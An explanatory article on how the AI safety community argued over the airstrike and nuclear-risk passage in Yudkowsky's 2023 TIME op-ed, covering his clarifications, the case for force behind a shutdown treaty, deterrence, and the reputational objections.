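# How the AI safety community reacted to the call for airstrikes on rogue data centers in Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME op-ed

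## What the op-ed proposed and what its author added

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an opinion article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on artificial intelligence, calling for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems. If a country outside an international agreement to stop built a large data center for AI, he wrote, other governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. This passage divided the AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, organisations, funders and forum writers concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Some thought it was an honest statement of what a working treaty involves, others thought it had wrecked the field's credibility, and others rejected the policy itself. Much of the dispute was over what Yudkowsky had proposed, which both supporters and critics have misdescribed.

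### The author and the letter he answered

In a note to Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), TIME introduced him as a decision theorist who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence. Artificial general intelligence means a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and aligning it means getting it to act as people intend. MIRI, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had long favoured technical research over policy, so his call for treaties and airstrikes was a departure for him and a shock to his readers. He has continued on this theme. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) call an instant bestseller in *If Anyone Builds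 It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger is extreme even among people who worry about it. Will Henshall, who profiled him for TIME later in 2023, gave Yudkowsky's figure as a 99% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Members of the safety community call such a number a p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The enforcement passage accepts one danger to reduce another, and someone with a p(doom) of 99% would judge that trade very differently from someone at 5%.

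Yudkowsky wrote the op-ed in response to an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought the pause was better than nothing, but he saw no plan that six more months would make workable. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long. He also did not expect researchers to be able to learn from failures and fix them, as engineers usually do, because the first failure with a superhuman system might kill everyone.

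### From moratorium to airstrike

Yudkowsky wanted to stop training runs, the computations that produce AI models. A developer starts with billions of arbitrary numbers and uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust them over weeks or months, until the program performs well. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large group of them working together is called a GPU cluster.

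The TIME op-ed first proposes an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Yudkowsky wrote that if he were free to write any law, he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as it was not trained on internet text and its training stopped before it could talk or plan. He would drop that exemption immediately if it complicated matters.

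Next he asked governments to shut down existing large clusters and set a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system. The ceiling would have to fall over time, because programmers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. If better methods halved the requirement every year, for example, then after three years a fixed ceiling would allow systems that once needed eight times the permitted amount.

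Yudkowsky proposed multinational agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and wanted governments to track every GPU sold. If intelligence shows that "a country outside the agreement" is building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In this debate, a rogue data center is a large site that trains AI in defiance of an international ban, whether or not its host country has signed. In the other contested sentence, a few lines later, he wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

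The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of the argument took place, carried an early link post of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* that differs from TIME's version by a few words in the line denying exceptions to governments and militaries. The sentences about enforcement match, so differences between the copies don't explain the dispute.

### Why there would be something to strike

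An airstrike makes sense only against a target that is large, fixed and hard to hide, and frontier training has so far required sites like that. The chips must repeatedly exchange intermediate results during a run, so developers pack them into one site, or a few, with very fast connections between them. Such a site can draw as much electricity as a town and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. It also takes months or years to build, which gives an intelligence service time to notice.

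The chips offer another point of control. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky observed that there is plenty of land for data centers and plenty of companies ready to fill them, but that Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, cannot make as many as its customers want to buy. The version of the policy he described there, which differs slightly from the one in TIME, would gather the costly specialised chips into a limited number of data centers and permit their use only under international supervision.

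An airstrike can interrupt training, but it cannot recall a finished model, which is a computer file that may already have been copied elsewhere. The falling ceiling on computing power also makes enforcement harder, because as dangerous systems need less computing, they can be trained at smaller sites that are harder to find. A government that expected an attack could also bury its chips or spread them out, though this would cost money and slow training.

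Recent attacks show that aircraft and missiles can reach data centers. According to a newsletter item, X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026), Iranian forces sent Shahed drones against two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and a third commercial site, in Bahrain, was also hit. In TIME that October, Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) described attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. Nobody launched these attacks to enforce a limit on AI training, so they bear only on whether a strike is physically possible.

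### What Yudkowsky added

Yudkowsky answered his first critics on Twitter, and some reposts of the TIME piece include his answers as notes dated 30 and 31 March. In the earlier note, he mostly defended having mentioned force at all, arguing that every law and treaty ultimately rests on it. He also invited critics to argue that his treaty was not worth the force it might require, and wrote that he had been frank about that force partly to help them make that case.

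In his note of 31 March, Yudkowsky mainly explained what he had meant about nuclear weapons. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with conventional weapons, even if its owner was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. The "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the owner would carry out that threat. He said he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons before the other side does.

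He gave the example of Russia starting to build a large GPU cluster that Britain, the United States and China all believe might kill everyone. He argued that the three allies would attack it even if they were certain of a nuclear response, because they would consider the cluster a greater threat to their own people. They should therefore announce this well in advance. He thought the worst case was Russia wrongly expecting the allies to back down, and he blamed misunderstandings of this sort for both world wars. He added that the allies would need to be just as explicit if their belief about the cluster was false. His argument for clarity holds up well on its own, but it gives no reason to adopt the policy.

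Critics had pointed out that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be doing something "extraordinary", though he thought Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was a precedent. He still defended the proposal, arguing that a ban that waited for every country to volunteer would never come into force. His plan depended on a coalition able to act even if Russia stayed out.

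Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen. He knew the proposal was far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that a person can propose in public and still be taken seriously. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options and that he now expected everyone to die. He was describing the step that a group of nuclear powers could still take if enough people decided they wanted to live. Criticism of the proposal as unrealistic therefore repeats something he had said himself.

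Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wrote that TIME had given him one day to write the article because it would not have been topical otherwise. He wrote that he had thought he was wording the part about the airstrike quite carefully, and he did not blame the deadline for how it came out. In the same essay he used North Korea as his example instead of Russia, and said it had around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he argued, the great powers should tell it to shut the site down or lose it to conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, and he did not think the possibility should decide the matter.

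### Four readings of the passage

People arguing about the passage have attributed at least four proposals to it: that someone should bomb data centers now, that states should use nuclear weapons first, that private individuals should attack AI companies, and that states should strike to protect a ban already in place.

In the article, the strike depends on an agreement that did not exist in 2023 and does not exist today. Without it, there is no "country outside the agreement" and no moratorium to breach. The idea that Yudkowsky wanted an immediate strike comes mostly from shorthand summaries. Futurism, a technology news site, summarized the article as a call to bomb data centers and wrote that he wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary", which was Futurism's own phrase. Yudkowsky did ask governments to shut down all large clusters immediately and unconditionally, but by law and treaty.

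The claim that Yudkowsky advocated nuclear first use has slightly more support, though he did not call for it in the article. The sentence about nuclear exchange does not make clear who would fire first. He added the words "initiated by the other country" only in his note two days later, and a hurried reader who had just seen AI ranked above nuclear war could easily miss the difference between risking a nuclear exchange and starting one. He insisted that any plain reading would show it, which seems too strong. Even so, his meaning clearly fits the sentence better, because willingness to run a risk of nuclear exchange is an odd way to describe starting one.

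Yudkowsky had also said something worse in an earlier, unscripted remark. As quoted by a commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he imagined a world that had survived, with the United States and China bound by a treaty to use nuclear weapons. Another commenter quoted his later response, in which he said he had been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse that as policy, and added, "I recant and apologize". People who remember him talking about nuclear enforcement may be remembering this remark, which was not in the op-ed and which he has withdrawn.

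The article does not support private attacks. The actors in the passage are states with diplomats, intelligence services and air forces. In the note of 30 March, Yudkowsky distinguished lawful force, which states use under publicly declared rules, from unlawful force, and gave the shooting of a city councillor over a bad zoning law as an example of what he did not endorse. The wording alone cannot show whether such a passage might encourage violence that its author rejects.

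The text supports reading the proposal as a strike by states to protect an existing ban, but Yudkowsky's defenders tend to leave out that the target in the passage is a country outside the agreement. Henshall summarised the plan as agreements that would allow airstrikes "in the case of violations". Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), a recorded debate with the software engineer John Alioto, spoke of enforcement against a violator of a treaty adopted by democratic vote. Alioto replied that this misstated Yudkowsky's position, and the op-ed's wording gives his objection some support. The country has broken no promise, and the strike would come while it was still building the cluster, before any training run had begun.

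Yudkowsky's wording makes it easy to miss that the strikes could target countries outside the agreement, because he called building a data center there a violation of the moratorium, as though a worldwide ban bound countries that had never accepted it. A hostile commenter under the forum's link post of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* described the proposal more accurately than many of Yudkowsky's friends did. The commenter said Yudkowsky was asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes on countries that allow the construction of powerful AI, including nuclear powers.

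## The defence: a treaty that works must be backed by force

Most people who defended the enforcement passage were not keen on airstrikes. They thought that anyone who wants a shutdown treaty, an international ban on training AI above a set amount of computing power, has already accepted that somebody may have to enforce it. They thought Yudkowsky had only stated what other treaty supporters leave out.

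### Why the treaty would need force

The argument depends on the claim that a superhuman AI would kill people everywhere, no matter where it was trained. If Yudkowsky is right, a country that bans large training runs on its own gets no lasting protection, because a data center in Iceland, his example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, would endanger the country's citizens as much as one at home. Carbon emissions are different, since a country that cuts them slows global warming a little even if its neighbours do nothing.

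Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, made a similar point about companies in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023). He was answering the worry that a limited pause would favour the least responsible developers. He didn't think this mattered much, because a responsible company might avoid destroying the world itself and still have no safe way to use its AI to deal with everyone else's. But he thought a few years of delay could be decisive if the world used them to set up a "global, internationally enforced pause". So a limited pause is worth something even to people who share Yudkowsky's outlook, as long as a stricter one follows.

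A government that doubts the danger has good reasons to ignore a ban, because powerful AI could bring wealth and military advantage. In his note of 30 March, Yudkowsky wrote that making a treaty effective might take sanctions that starve families, or a war that kills people outright. He compared this with ordinary law, under which people who defy the rules go to jail and guards may shoot those who try to escape. Very few lawbreakers are shot, but a fine works partly because the state can do something worse to a person who won't pay it.

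Defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum stressed how many steps would come before a strike. In the discussion under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter expected that once the major powers had agreed on a treaty, smaller countries would probably shut down a rogue data center when asked. If they refused, diplomacy would come next, then economic sanctions, and military force only if those failed. Another commenter saw nothing unusual in the proposal, since many in that community believe artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. This commenter did think Yudkowsky was unusually frank about what it means to treat AI as governments treat nuclear proliferation.

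Greg Colbourn, in the same thread, took "rogue" to mean a reckless private group, and hoped that even a nuclear-armed host country would rein it in before outsiders attacked. A commenter named Jason replied that such a group would have to operate on some country's territory, and could hardly gather the money and talent unless that country allowed it. This seems right for the sites of 2023, which were too large for a government to overlook. The sequence of diplomacy, sanctions and strike came mostly from Yudkowsky's defenders. In the op-ed, he went straight from an intelligence report to an airstrike, and he explained the role of diplomacy only later.

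The nuclear comparison supports the defence less than it seems to. Governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons mainly through inspections, export controls and sanctions. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs anyway, and no coalition bombed them to prevent it. The countries that set up this system also kept their own weapons, whereas a shutdown treaty would require the leading AI powers to give up what they were denying to others.

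Defenders can reply that the world survived four more nuclear powers but would not survive one superhuman AI. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, a commenter pointed out that governments have long had the option of airstrikes on enrichment plants, even though the risk of human extinction from one more nuclear state is far below 10%. If the risk from AI is that high, it should justify at least as strong a response. Earlier in the same discussion, a critic argued that countries rarely go to war over breaches of arms treaties, and that people should treat a call for preemptive war very differently from a proposal for an ordinary federal law.

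Some treaties are backed by very little force. One defender on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a country flouting the Biological Weapons Convention could expect retaliation, plausibly including military action. But the convention has no inspection system, and nobody attacked the Soviet Union for running a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. That makes the convention a poor example of a treaty enforced by force, but it does show how a ban can fail without enforcement.

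Other agreements have worked better without airstrikes. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied largely on reciprocity, since each side knew that if it cheated, the other could start building again. Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. A country that wins a case at the World Trade Organization may raise tariffs on a loser that won't comply.

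These methods may not be enough to enforce an AI ban. Reciprocity looks especially weak, because a country that answered a forbidden training run with one of its own would leave the world with two dangerous systems. Sanctions take time, and North Korea enlarged its arsenal while under them. A trade embargo might work better against AI than it did against nuclear weapons, because few companies can make the chips, but it would do little about chips a country already had. Yudkowsky therefore has a fair case that his treaty would need a stronger last resort than most treaties do. But that case depends on his view of AI, and the general observation that law involves force adds little to it.

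That observation also leaves open how much force is proportionate. A state may tow an illegally parked car but may not shoot the driver, though both would be uses of force to uphold a law. To justify an airstrike, a defender needs an estimate of the danger from the data center, some reason to think the strike would reduce it, and an idea of how the attacked country would respond. One LessWrong critic accepted that people should do whatever achieves an overwhelmingly important goal, but did not believe that bombing GPU clusters in other countries would do much for AI safety.

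Force may also matter less in practice than the argument implies. The political scientist Murray Edelman remarked that force is a sign of weakness in politics, which Econlib (2010), an economics website, took to suggest that some political power rests on consent. Most governments would presumably stay away from a machine they believed would kill their own citizens, even without threats. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and published a long defence of the op-ed soon after it appeared, hoped for something like this. He thought a deal would be strongly in China's national interest, and that countries could enforce limits on training with little chance of having to bomb anything.

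### Orwell, Heinlein and the price of a policy

Yudkowsky thought it would be dishonest to argue for a treaty that needs force behind it and leave the discussion of force to diplomats. In the note of 30 March, he credited George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to acknowledge in his writing that "politics rests on force".

Yudkowsky took from Orwell the idea that euphemism helps governments get away with atrocities. If officials describe mass graves in vague language, the public can support a brutal policy without asking whether it was worth the harm. Heinlein, as Yudkowsky read him, thought it beneath citizens' dignity to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carry guns on their behalf. In the same spirit, a person who eats meat should be willing to visit a farm and try killing a chicken. Yudkowsky added that both writers thought laws,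 treaties and wars could be worth the harm they cause, but wanted people to be honest about that harm.

By this standard, an advocate who asks for an effective treaty without mentioning that it could lead to war is hiding the risk. Yudkowsky complained that critics who presented his call for law as a call for "violence" were punishing him for being open about that risk, when he had invited them to debate the risk itself.

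Within days, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including some opponents, were arguing over how likely extinction would have to be to justify risking nuclear war. An op-ed that asked only for "strong international cooperation" probably wouldn't have prompted that argument. Mowshowitz also quoted a pseudonymous commentator known as Roon, who appreciated Yudkowsky's intellectual honesty and looked down on people who predict doom with high confidence but won't say such things outright. The economist Tyler Cowen instead took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that he was not so intelligent. Mowshowitz replied that if high intelligence involves hiding one's true beliefs, Cowen should think about what that implies for highly intelligent AI.

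The honesty argument is weakest where it moves from not hiding a policy's consequences to stating them in the article. Three days after the op-ed, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, addressed this step in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), though the post itself does not mention Yudkowsky. Ngo wrote that people on LessWrong and in some academic philosophy consider a claim separately from what it might imply, which he called decoupling, but that people in policy debates expect a speaker to address the implications too, and treat silence about them as careless or evasive.

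Ngo's example was the claim that, all else equal, it is worse for a child to die by accident than for an old person to be murdered. Philosophers would hear a ranking of two bad outcomes, while an audience used to policy debate might hear partial approval of murdering old people to save children. Yudkowsky's sentence prioritizing preventing extinction by AI over preventing nuclear war can be misunderstood in the same way. As Ngo pointed out, someone can think a war is the lesser evil and still refuse to start it. They might have a moral rule against starting wars, or worry that endorsing one would make others more likely.

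A speaker can prevent such misunderstandings with enough careful explanation. Ngo thought that some people would reasonably decide this wasn't worth the effort and leave the statement out. He did not consider this dishonest, but saw it as a response to how much effort communicating takes. If Ngo is right, Yudkowsky could have asked for a treaty "enforced by military means if necessary" and left the ranking of catastrophes for a longer piece without deceiving anyone. Mowshowitz, though sympathetic, would have asked for the same ban without the two most quoted sentences. A LessWrong commenter thought Yudkowsky should first have worked out a detailed proposal with policy experts, then pointed readers to it.

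Yudkowsky later also defended being explicit by saying that, if he had left out the airstrike, the same critics would have said he didn't realise somebody might have to enforce his treaty. He was probably right about some of them, but a brief reference to military enforcement would have answered that criticism too. The honesty argument is a good defence against people who thought he should have pretended the treaty would be painless, though it does not show that he needed to write the passage as he did to be honest.

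Yudkowsky's phrase "some risk of nuclear exchange" is a soft way to describe the possible destruction of cities, and it gives no idea of the odds. In the comments on Ngo's post, one participant complained that "run some risk" was vague and could mean many different things.

### Threats that prevent what they threaten

Apart from any value in candour itself, Yudkowsky wanted governments to be explicit so that others would not misjudge their resolve. As in his example of Russia, a government that underestimates other countries' resolve may build a forbidden cluster and cause a war that neither side wanted.

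Suppose the government would gain one unit from finishing the cluster and lose four if it were bombed. Building then looks worthwhile if the government puts the chance of a strike below 20%, where the expected gain and loss are equal. Suppose also that the allies are almost certain to attack, but the government puts the chance at 10%. It builds, and the allies bomb the site. A warning clear enough to raise its estimate to 50% would have prevented both the construction and the strike. Mowshowitz compared this to the willingness to shoot bank robbers, which is meant to deter robberies.

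In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky cited Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as historical support. He said that on one view of 1939, Hitler read British warnings himself and mistook their diplomatic politeness for a willingness to give way.

The Kuwait case fits his argument. About a week before the invasion, the American ambassador told Saddam that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. Poland is a harder case, because Britain had publicly guaranteed its independence five months before Germany attacked. Hitler had watched Britain yield over Czechoslovakia the year before, and he seems to have doubted that it would fight this time. A threat has to be believable as well as clear, and plain wording only helps with clarity. Backing down from a public threat also harms a government, which makes the threat more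 credible but leaves the government fewer ways out of a crisis.

This problem would be acute for the allies in Yudkowsky's scenario, because they would be threatening to attack a nuclear power that had promised to retaliate. That power would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Yudkowsky might answer that people who believe a data center is about to kill their children aren't bluffing, but the allies would still have to convince the rival government that they believed it.

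The deterrence argument also concerns what governments should tell each other. A writer in TIME cannot threaten anyone on behalf of the United States or China, so the argument can't by itself justify publishing the passage in a magazine. But Yudkowsky was urging governments to make a particular commitment, and he could hardly do that without describing it. If he was aiming for clarity, he should have written the sentence about nuclear exchange more clearly.

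Even sympathetic readers misread the op-ed. Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, defended it on the Effective Altruism Forum as a policy backed by whatever response was needed to enforce it, plausibly including a nuclear one. Bensinger objected that Yudkowsky had not written this, and had mentioned nuclear war to show the scale of the danger from AI. Eth explained that he had imagined nuclear weapons might be necessary against hardened data centers, but he withdrew the remark because Yudkowsky had by then ruled out nuclear use.

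In the discussion of Ngo's post, one commenter blamed this kind of mistake on how hard the sentence is to follow. Readers familiar with deterrence would fit it into what they already knew about red lines, while others would struggle to keep track of all its parts and replace it with something simpler and crazier. The commenter thought a short lecture on international relations would have improved the article. A less forgiving reply was that most smart people who spent five minutes looking for where a misreading would do the most harm would have picked out the nuclear sentences, and that easy changes to the wording would have helped. Yudkowsky himself had to clarify two days later who would fire first, which somewhat supports the reply.

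The deterrence argument is also in some tension with the appeal to Heinlein. In his note of 30 March, Yudkowsky wrote that threatening people with sanctions or war and then not having to follow through is not very different morally from doing it. He counted this as Heinlein's side, and thought Orwell would care more about how many people actually died. Someone who sides with Heinlein therefore can't treat a successful threat as having almost no moral weight, while for someone who sides with Orwell, the best argument for the policy is that the strike never happens.

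### What people mean by "a call for violence"

Many critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence without weighing the downsides of his proposal. Mowshowitz considered this accusation fundamentally misleading. He argued that a call for violence ordinarily means urging people to commit unlawful acts that no state has sanctioned, or urging a war or some other specific and imminent attack. He wanted no private person to use violence over AI, but he would have welcomed AI laws that governments enforced in the usual way, with armed police in the background. Nearly everyone who isn't a pacifist holds similar views and sees no contradiction in them.

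Before the op-ed, Yudkowsky already accepted that states could use force to uphold a ban, while opposing violence initiated by individuals. His call for airstrikes in TIME was a more vivid version of this position. In February 2023 he denied that people working on AI alignment advocated violence. When critics objected, he explained that he meant individuals initiating force, and that he still wanted police to exist. He had also favoured an international ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and he accepted that this meant supporting, in principle, police or even military action against laboratories working on superpathogens. He added that if there were a treaty against large AI training runs, he would back it with all his heart.

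Stefan Schubert, a researcher who writes about effective altruism, mocked the confusion with an imaginary conversation that Mowshowitz reproduced. One person condemns the idea of terrorism against AI laboratories in the strongest terms. The other concludes that this person must oppose any ambitious regulation of AI, since all regulation is ultimately backed by violence. Mowshowitz also reported that Ngo, Alyssa Vance and Joe Zimmerman had warned against erasing the distinction. If speeding fines and firebombs both count as "violence", a person who says they oppose violence reveals little about their view of firebombing.

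Some readers rejected the distinction anyway. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether people who found state violence so different had reached that view by reflection or merely absorbed it from their teachers. Yudkowsky had already conceded in his note that lawful force is not always right and unlawful force not always wrong, and said a case could be made for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. In 2026 he said the difference was that lawful force is predictable, because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid its penalties. This gives the distinction a practical basis that doesn't depend on trusting the state. It also makes advance warning essential, because a country can't avoid an attack if it doesn't know its data center might provoke one.

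Force needs more than predictability to be lawful, since a gang that publishes its protection fees is also predictable. Ngo defined lawful force as force used by legitimate authorities, meaning those that people generally look to and expect others to accept. Unlawful force, in his account, is unilateral and makes it harder for everyone to cooperate in avoiding violence. He observed that there is a strong taboo against advocating violence by individuals, or by governments against their own citizens, but not against advocating widely supported military interventions abroad. He wanted people to respect that taboo.

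Under these definitions, the usual accusation that Yudkowsky called for violence fails. He asked for state action under a rule announced in advance, and no strike was imminent because there was no treaty to enforce. Mowshowitz's definition also covers calls to launch a war, and bombing another country's data center would normally be an act of war, but the passage falls outside his definition because the strike was conditional. Ngo's test is harder to pass because it depends on how widely other countries would accept the coalition's authority, and a country that had never signed the treaty would have an obvious reason to reject it.

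## The objection that the passage harmed the field's reputation

Some of Yudkowsky's critics in the safety community were less troubled by his ethics than by how the passage would make everyone else who warned about AI look. Publishing it could have done harm even if he was honest about enforcement and was not calling for violence.

### What the critics feared

Their argument starts from Yudkowsky's concession that governments were not going to adopt his plan. If so, no airstrike would ever protect anyone, and describing one would mainly affect the reputation of people who worry about AI. A researcher asking an official for something modest, such as safety tests before a company releases a model, might first have to convince the official that she didn't support airstrikes. Engineers at AI companies, who would have to build any safety measure, might stop listening to people who seemed to regard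 their workplaces as targets. Yudkowsky could accept these consequences for himself, but most of them would fall on other people.

In an early comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who appears to be the alignment researcher Jacques Thibodeau wrote that he didn't think the proposal would work. He therefore expected the field to lose credibility and to find it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. He was also less convinced of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the main AI organisations. He expected the article to "just alienate people", and thought a call to speed up alignment research might catch on better than a call for long bans.

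Thibodeau trusted the AI organisations more than Yudkowsky did, and someone who hopes that companies will adopt safety research loses a lot if their staff stop taking it seriously. Yudkowsky saw no chance of survival if the companies carried on, so he had much less reason to protect their goodwill. Another commenter thought the op-ed would help people who wanted governments to slow AI down, even if it hurt those who wanted to stay friendly with the companies. This commenter expected developers to be angry but thought they would have to comply if governments became alarmed enough. Their own worry was that people might ignore the next warning if AI kept advancing for a few years and nothing very bad happened.

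In the same discussion, Wil Perkins pleaded with others not to share the article outside rationalist and effective altruist circles, especially with people who knew little about AI safety. He feared it could drastically change newcomers' opinion of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and includes many people in the safety community. TIME had already published the piece, and one commenter put the magazine's print readership at 1.6 million and pointed out that Yudkowsky never mentioned effective altruism. Other users downvoted Perkins's comment. Larks considered downvoting it too but didn't, and disliked seeing people criticised on public relations grounds for sharing true and widely available information.

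At least one AI developer took offense at the op-ed, but cutting the airstrike passage would not have addressed the complaint. In a comment, the developer objected to Yudkowsky's claim that researchers who believe they are about to kill everyone press on because each expects the others to continue regardless. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," the developer wrote.

Yudkowsky's later example of a Russian data center also caused some trouble. On LessWrong, a reader from outside the United States found the talk of bombing Russian sites unpleasant and thought it sounded like Western bias. A Russian who was translating Mowshowitz's post about the op-ed replaced "Russian" with "other country's" because it felt safer. These are only two readers, but a campaign for a worldwide treaty needs to avoid putting off people outside the West.

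### The same ban without the two sentences

Mowshowitz took a middle position. He thought Yudkowsky's proposal was the only known sane one for anyone who shared Yudkowsky's beliefs about the danger. He himself saw a substantial probability of human extinction, but he hoped that dangerous systems would prove harder to build than people feared, and he did not think a ban was the only way to survive. He therefore supported global limits on training runs but was willing to sacrifice less for them than Yudkowsky was. He added that many people shouldn't support the proposal as it stood, because they did not share the beliefs behind it.

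Mowshowitz would have dropped the two most quoted sentences and accepted a less stark article, even if he had fully shared Yudkowsky's view of the risk. He did not want to give an excuse to people who wanted to avoid discussing it.

Mowshowitz's account of the reaction suggests that the critics had a point. According to him, the loudest voices reasoned that because Yudkowsky had said something awful, nobody was allowed to argue about the dangers of superintelligence any more. He worried that opponents would routinely answer frank talk about extinction by calling the speaker one of those bad people who want to bomb things. He considered this bad faith and urged others to resist it. He may be right, but a writer who wants to change policy has to expect some readers to argue in bad faith.

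Mowshowitz still did not call Yudkowsky's decision wrong. He thought that boldness sometimes works, and that it is hard to know which bold statements win attention and which only provoke a backlash. He was more critical of what happened afterwards, when Yudkowsky felt obliged to answer every hypothetical question strangers asked him online. Mowshowitz thought at least two of the answers were incorrect and unwise, and that some of the questions served mainly to create openings for attack. So some of the damage that people blame on the op-ed may have come from the arguments on Twitter.

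Readers of his post were divided about the wording. One had first thought that "make it illegal" would have been enough, without describing enforcement. This reader later became unsure, since politicians often promise long prison sentences when they propose a law, and a misunderstanding that drew attention was probably better than silence. Another assumed that Yudkowsky knew the wording would cut him off from funding and professional contacts, and had given up on academics and chief executives in order to reach the public. If that is right, he expected the same losses as his critics did, but doubted that the funding and contacts would have helped.

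### Who speaks for the field

Several defenders questioned whether one writer could damage a whole field. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought a unified public message about AI risk was unlikely, because the subject affects everyone and many people would weigh in, including some who would publicly contradict Yudkowsky. The commenter also didn't want "message discipline".

The same commenter argued that people would increasingly judge each person's credibility separately. A bad article might have hurt everybody when only a few major news articles had covered AI risk. By the spring of 2023, the people raising concerns included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the commenter thought readers were less likely to lump them together.

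This seems right about Hinton, whose standing never depended on Yudkowsky's. It is less reassuring for a young policy researcher whom an official knows only as someone from the AI safety world. The objection was mostly about such people, who have no separate reputation.

### The evidence from spring 2023

The day after publication, the op-ed came up at the White House. According to The American Presidency Project's transcript, a reporter asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October, and said a "comprehensive process" was under way. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone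 on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the reporter as its own Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky.

Mowshowitz counted Doocy's question as a sign that boldness can work, but compared the answer to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television hosts dismiss a warning about a comet. Few opinion articles reach the White House briefing room within a day. But Doocy quoted the prediction of extinction and did not mention airstrikes or nuclear war, so he might have asked the same question about an article without the enforcement passage. Jean-Pierre also gave him much the same answer about Yudkowsky as she had just given about the letter. She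 said the administration was taking the subject very seriously, so she did not treat all of it as disreputable, but she made no visible concession to the op-ed. Some coverage concentrated on the laughter. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* presented the exchange as comedy about a "looming robot apocalypse".

Press coverage is the critics' best evidence. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is a harsh but recognisable version of Yudkowsky's ranking of the two dangers. The article itself goes further and says he wants to "threaten to nuke countries" that won't stop their research, which he had not proposed. It then attacks the worry behind the passage, accusing him of inventing a monster and demanding that world leaders fear it too. The writer preferred to discuss scams and wrongful arrests based on facial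 recognition. This is the damage the critics expected, in which the airstrike passage becomes a reason to dismiss the risk. But the writer also thought current AI systems had essentially no mind, and brought up an old embarrassment from Yudkowsky's forum, so a milder op-ed might not have been treated more kindly.

Other outlets were less hostile. Business Insider opened with the call to shut everything down and summarised it neutrally. Even Futurism, which emphasised the bombing, said a survey of experts gave Yudkowsky "the receipts" for his concern. It also quoted him explaining why people might not survive creating something much smarter than themselves, so a reader drawn in by the bombing would at least have come across the argument.

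Users of the Effective Altruism Forum also disagreed about the reaction on Twitter. One, whom another user addressed as lilly, searched for the article's link, sorted the results by date and found that a minority of responses were negative. Another posted nearly twenty critical tweets. Lilly then tried a more useful check by sending the article to four friends. None worked on AI, belonged to the effective altruism movement or lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and she had discussed AI risk with only one before.

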